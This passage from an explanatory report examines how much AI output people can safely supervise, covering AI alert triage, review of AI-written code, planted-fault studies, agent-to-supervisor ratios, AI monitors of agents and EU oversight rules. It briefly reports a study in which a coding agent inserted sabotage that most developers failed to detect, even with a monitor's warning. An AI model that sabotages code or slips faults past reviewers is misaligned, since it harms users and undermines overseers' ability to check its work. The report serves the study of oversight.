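The delay includes the time taken to notice the failure, so complacency lowers the limit. The limit also depends on whether planners assume a typical delay or a longer one. If most teams stop arrivals within two minutes but some take five, the limit falls from 30 aircraft to 20 when planners allow for the slower teams. The National Research Council warned that policymakers need to make this choice deliberately. The manual limit may need lowering too, because a controller who has just taken over may not manage 15 aircraft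 straight away.

The numbers are invented, apart from the eight minutes, and setting a real limit would require measuring how long controllers take to respond to unexpected failures. But the calculation shows that the limit depends heavily on whether neighbouring sectors can hold back arrivals, which they can do only if their own software still works. If one failure stops the software across a region that takes an hour to cross, closing the region to new traffic removes only a tenth of the aircraft in the six minutes left after a two-minute delay. The limit then falls from 30 aircraft per sector to 16, barely more than a controller can handle by hand. To keep most of the extra capacity safely, the region would need a backup that doesn't fail at the same time as the main system.

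## Supervising AI that triages alerts, writes code or acts as an agent

An air traffic controller soon finds out when the software that keeps aircraft apart stops working, and can still see every aircraft on the screen. When an AI system wrongly closes a security alert or writes faulty code, the error is harder to notice because the result looks like finished work. A manager can therefore keep increasing the amount of AI output one person supervises without seeing anything go wrong. Whether that amount is safe depends on how much of the output people check and how many of the errors they find.

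### When software closes the alerts

AI triage software does the lookups that take up much of a first-line analyst's shift. It closes the alerts that appear harmless and passes on the rest, so the analyst never sees an alert that the software closes by mistake. The analyst reads a few selected alerts instead of working through the whole queue. If each of those takes 20 minutes, an analyst can still complete only about 14 in a shift, but if the software passes on one alert in 100, those 14 come from a queue of about 1,400.

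The Cloud Security Alliance test that found signs of fatigue in 148 security staff also measured their accuracy. Participants investigated two alerts, one about publicly accessible cloud storage and one about failed logins, and decided whether each needed further action.

| | Ordinary tools | With Dropzone AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the storage alert | 68% | 97% |
| Right about the login alert | 63% | 85% |
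| Fall in completeness from one alert to the next | 29% | 16% |

People with the AI product were also 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. If that means they needed 45% or 61% less time, a 20-minute alert would take about 11 or 8 minutes, and an analyst could complete 26 or 36 alerts per shift instead of 14.

Dropzone AI's product was the only one tested. Participants were asked how likely they were to recommend it, and in its summary the alliance urges SOC managers to adopt this kind of tool. The size of the advantage also depends on the comparison group, which did only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing yes or no.

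Even if the results are accurate, they apply to people using AI to investigate alerts they have already been given. The test did not measure how often the software would close an alert about a real attack without showing it to anyone, which is the error that matters most when the software does the triage.

### Checking the alerts that nobody reads

Suppose a vendor reports that its software received 3,200 alerts and passed six to analysts. To check whether the other 3,194 were harmless, analysts reopen 300 at random and find that all 300 were.

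The software may still have wrongly closed about 1% of the alerts. If it had, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The sample therefore rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. An error rate of 1% would mean about 32 missed alerts out of 3,194. If the six that reached analysts were all real, the software might have found only 6 of 38 real alerts.

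Checking 300 alerts at five minutes each takes about five analyst shifts. Analysts would have to check about 1,250 alerts, which would take 22 shifts, to show with the same confidence that the software missed fewer than six.

Random samples are also likely to miss attacks when attacks are very rare. At the Illinois research centre described earlier, only 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks. At that rate, a program that closed every alert without examining any would pass the 300-alert check about 97% of the time.

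A SOC can learn more by planting simulated attacks, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images. If the software flags all 50 planted attacks for an analyst, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 6%. The result may not hold for a new method of attack. Planted attacks and random checks therefore work best together, with extra checks on the types of alert where a mistake would do the most harm.

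The people doing these checks should make their own decision before they see the software's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research that found people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

Conklin and colleagues propose building such checks into AI triage on a submarine, where one technician watches the security display along with the combat systems. Software would estimate the technician's workload from the boat's depth, recent manoeuvres and the number of nearby vessels, and show fewer low-value alerts as the workload rose. But a submarine is often busiest when an intrusion would do the most damage, so the software would let more alerts through whenever outside communications were active.

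The system would keep every alert it closed so that the alerts could be audited later, and would regularly make the technician review a sample. Conklin and colleagues think both features are necessary because a busy technician might otherwise start to approve whatever the software decided. They have not yet tested the design or shown that the boat's data can predict how well someone reviews alerts.

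### Twice as many code changes

Software companies have better records of what happens when AI produces more than people can check. A developer normally submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, for a colleague to review before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025 the head of technology at a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year.

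He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The 564 who were active for at least three months proposed an average of 21.2 changes each a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that AI alone multiplied the number of proposed changes by between 1.5 and 2.09. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly.

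The company also took on more developers, so the total number of changes grew 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, which roughly doubled each reviewer's load, and much of the review moved to software.

| Share of changes | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
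| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes without a human reviewer grew faster than these shares, because the total number of changes also grew. If the share rose from 11% to 32% while the total became 3.1 times as large, the number without a human reviewer rose about ninefold.

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers could probably have commented on more than three a month, and they may have read some changes carefully and found nothing to say. But changes labelled as AI-written were larger, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41 for the others. If reviewers had kept reading as closely, we would expect their comments to have increased with the amount of code.

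*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with it. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Comments on the rest may have fallen because reviewers had less time for everyone's code, or because some AI use went undetected.

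Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many faults those people catch.

### What reverts leave out

A stable share of reverts is some evidence that the code did not suddenly get worse. If weaker review had let many serious faults through, users would probably have run into them and developers would have reverted more changes. He and colleagues also found that, in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the codebase than to add a new feature there.

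But developers can revert a change only after someone notices a fault and traces it to that change. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. Developers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and they seldom revert code that works but is hard to maintain.

Rapid growth in output can also hide an increase in the share of changes that developers revert. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes three months after accepting them, and output grows by a quarter in that time. This month's reverts come from the smaller batch accepted three months ago but are divided by this month's larger total, so the measured share is only 1.6%. He and colleagues warn about this dilution. They also note that the company may have put its AI label on safer changes, and that their measures miss many defects and incidents.

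To measure missed faults properly, researchers would have to know where the faults were, which usually means planting them.

### One person checking one agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in code from an AI agent. Each of 36 people worked with one agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a fault that the tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

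The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. When they failed to fix a fault, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Staff who are missing faults would therefore probably tell their company that they are keeping up.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time went on repairing the fault, so the difference doesn't show that longer checks would have found more faults. But it does suggest that a ratio of agents to supervisors based on how long people usually take to accept an agent's work will leave too little time for cases where something is wrong.

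Participants were more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the task straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit earlier research on complacency. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Regular feedback on planted faults might help more than a general reminder to be careful.

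Programming skill seemed to matter too, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Deliberate sabotage may be even harder to catch. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitoring system warned them.

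Better displays of an agent's work may mostly save time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. If a manager used the time saved to give each person more agents, accuracy per task might stay just as low across more tasks.

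All of these studies are about individual pieces of work. Dissanayake's participants missed most of the hidden faults even though each had only one agent, so a low ratio of agents to people does not ensure good oversight.

### The human-agent ratio

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (April 2025) introduced the "human-agent ratio" as a measure for businesses. It advises managers to ask how many agents a task needs and how many people it takes to guide them. According to the report, a company wastes potential if it has too few agents per person, but people can't exercise proper judgement if there are too many. Microsoft said the right balance depends on the task and gave no number for either case.

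Developers who work closely with their agents still run only a few at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users at a research organisation, most of whom ran two to four coding sessions at a time. Each person's maximum was usually between three and eight, though one described delegating small, separate problems across 20 cloud sessions.

Long and colleagues then tested a tool that plans the work, keeps a record of each session and shows which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers spent 20 minutes on a set of coding tasks with the tool and 20 minutes on a similar set without it. With the tool, they ran an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest instead of 2.31, and completed 63% more tasks per minute. They said they could comfortably supervise an average of four agents in future with the tool and 2.56 without it.

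These results show that a better display can raise the number of agents people are willing to run. But participants did not have to review the code, and they did not feel significantly more in control or better able to correct an agent. The experiment varied the tool, not the number of agents, so it can't show how many errors people miss as they run more agents.

No published experiment seems to have measured how well people catch faults as they supervise more AI agents. Researchers could follow the trial of heart-monitor technicians described earlier, assign people one, two, four or eight agents, and count how many planted faults each person found.

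Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If people with one agent find 39% of the faults, researchers would need about 350 faults for each number of agents tested to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 29%. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 faults in total. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most existing work on AI oversight as either conceptual argument or controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks, which leaves managers with little evidence from real jobs.

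### Where fan-out stops working

Without such an experiment, a company might try to calculate the ratio from fan-out. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and its output takes 10 minutes to check, one person can supervise three agents. If a new version does the same work in 10 minutes, the fan-out falls to two. The person still checks six pieces of work an hour, so the company gets the same amount done with two agents as it did with three.

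The number of agents per person is therefore a poor measure of how much someone can supervise, and it is more useful to count the results they have to check per hour, as with alerts.

Agents can also produce work faster than people can read it. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a person concentrating on the code reads 20 to 40. One minute of output would then take 3.5 to 10 minutes to read, giving a fan-out of only 1.1 to 1.3. Real agents spend time searching and running tests, so the gap is probably smaller, but someone who supervises several busy coding agents probably still leaves much of the code unread. One developer in the interviews said, "I'm not looking at code", and read the agents' written notes instead.

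Agents' tasks vary more in length than radio calls or blood-pressure checks, and this makes waits longer. Suppose a reviewer receives four pieces of work an hour at random times from a large pool of agents, and each takes 12 minutes to check on average, so the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. If the checking times have a standard deviation of half the average, Kingman's approximation gives an average wait of 30 minutes. If a few very long reviews raise the standard deviation to three times the average, the average wait becomes four hours.

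Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much checking an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A reviewer could therefore cover about a third more work from the second system. Its errors may have been easier to predict, which would have let reviewers focus on the cases likely to be wrong.

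Fan-out also assumes that the machines work independently, but agents on the same project often don't. Of the 16 developers who tried the tool, 14 had previously had agents make overlapping or conflicting changes. Most of the interviewed developers avoided this by giving agents separate files or tasks. One found that sorting out overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another. As with aircraft, the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of agents.

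Separate files do not help when agents have to pass work to each other. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which one person worked with a team of AI agents. In 40% to 55% of corrections, more than one agent was involved in making, finding or fixing the error. The person caught another participant's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of corrections in the three experiments, and the agent leading the team did so in 18%, 25% and 22%.

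The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The lead agent also corrected the person, who had said there was no data when the files were already on disk. This is some evidence that people and agents can catch different errors. But the percentages cover only errors that somebody corrected, so they don't measure how many the whole team missed.

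*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that failures can arise from the interaction between agents even when one organisation controls them all. These failures are harder to stop when the agents belong to several organisations, because no single organisation can change or shut down the whole system. A supervisor who has checked each agent separately could still miss such a failure.

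### Whether people can stay in the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces more plans, tool calls and explanations than they can read, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough harmless requests, users start approving new ones without paying attention.

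People who no longer do the work may also lose the skill to judge it, and newcomers may never gain it. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers use people's approvals to train future systems, careless approvals could make those systems worse.

Parts of this argument have good support. The air traffic experiments found that people recover less well after automation has done the work, and Dissanayake's participants missed most hidden faults. The evidence that using AI agents gradually erodes people's skills is weaker, because much of it comes from other kinds of automation, other uses of AI and users' own accounts. To improve oversight, Mitchell and colleagues want companies to rotate supervisors, help them stay in practice and design agents that make people stop and think at important moments.

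Others expect companies to rely less on people watching every step. Microsoft reported in its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) that the number of active agents on its workplace platform had grown 15-fold in a year. It concluded that companies need agent evaluation systems that can keep up with this growth. Such systems could combine permissions, automated checks and sampling.

Letting an agent take harmless actions without approval can free up a great deal of its supervisor's time. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions an hour and a person spends 30 seconds approving each. The agent then needs 30 minutes of attention an hour, so someone who can be busy 80% of the time can supervise only one. If only three actions an hour need approval, the person can spend two minutes on each and supervise eight agents.

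This works only if the company knows in advance which actions can do harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may be impossible to reverse when they have lasting consequences, and that real-time oversight is difficult when many agents interact at high speed. Permissions have to block the most harmful actions, because a person may notice them too late.

Automated checks can reveal hidden faults. Dissanayake's participants readily identified faulty code when the tests failed. But a check adds most when it catches faults that people miss. If a person catches 39% of faults and a program catches 80%, together they miss about 12% if their errors are unrelated. If the person catches only faults that the program also catches, they miss 20%.

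AI systems can also monitor other agents. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI supervisors on 87 recorded agent runs, awarding points for damage they would have prevented and deducting points for interruptions. The best two scored 29.1 and 27.5, a difference too small to show which was better. Only 25 of the runs had succeeded, so failures were far more common than they would be in normal use. When most runs succeed, even a low rate of false alarms could create a lot of work for the people checking them.

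By checking samples of its agents' work, a company can learn how often they go wrong, which helps it decide whether to give them more freedom. These checks don't prevent individual errors, because the agent has usually finished by the time somebody looks. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can stop or correct an individual output, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over many outputs and change the system. A company that moves from approving every action to checking samples replaces much of its real-time oversight with systemic oversight.

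That trade-off is reasonable for work that people can easily correct later, such as a draft report. It is much riskier for security alerts, because if one is wrongly closed, an attacker may have copied the data before the next sample. The case for higher ratios is therefore strongest where mistakes show up quickly and can be reversed. Mitchell and colleagues' concerns are most serious where either condition is missing.

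### The European duty of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Those people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override it and intervene. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust the output too much.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many coding agents and alert-triage tools will probably fall outside the high-risk category.

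The Act sets no limit on how many systems or decisions one person may oversee. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A regulator that suspected this would have to judge whether the person had enough time and information to intervene, much as the ICO judged Capita's security staffing without a legal ratio.
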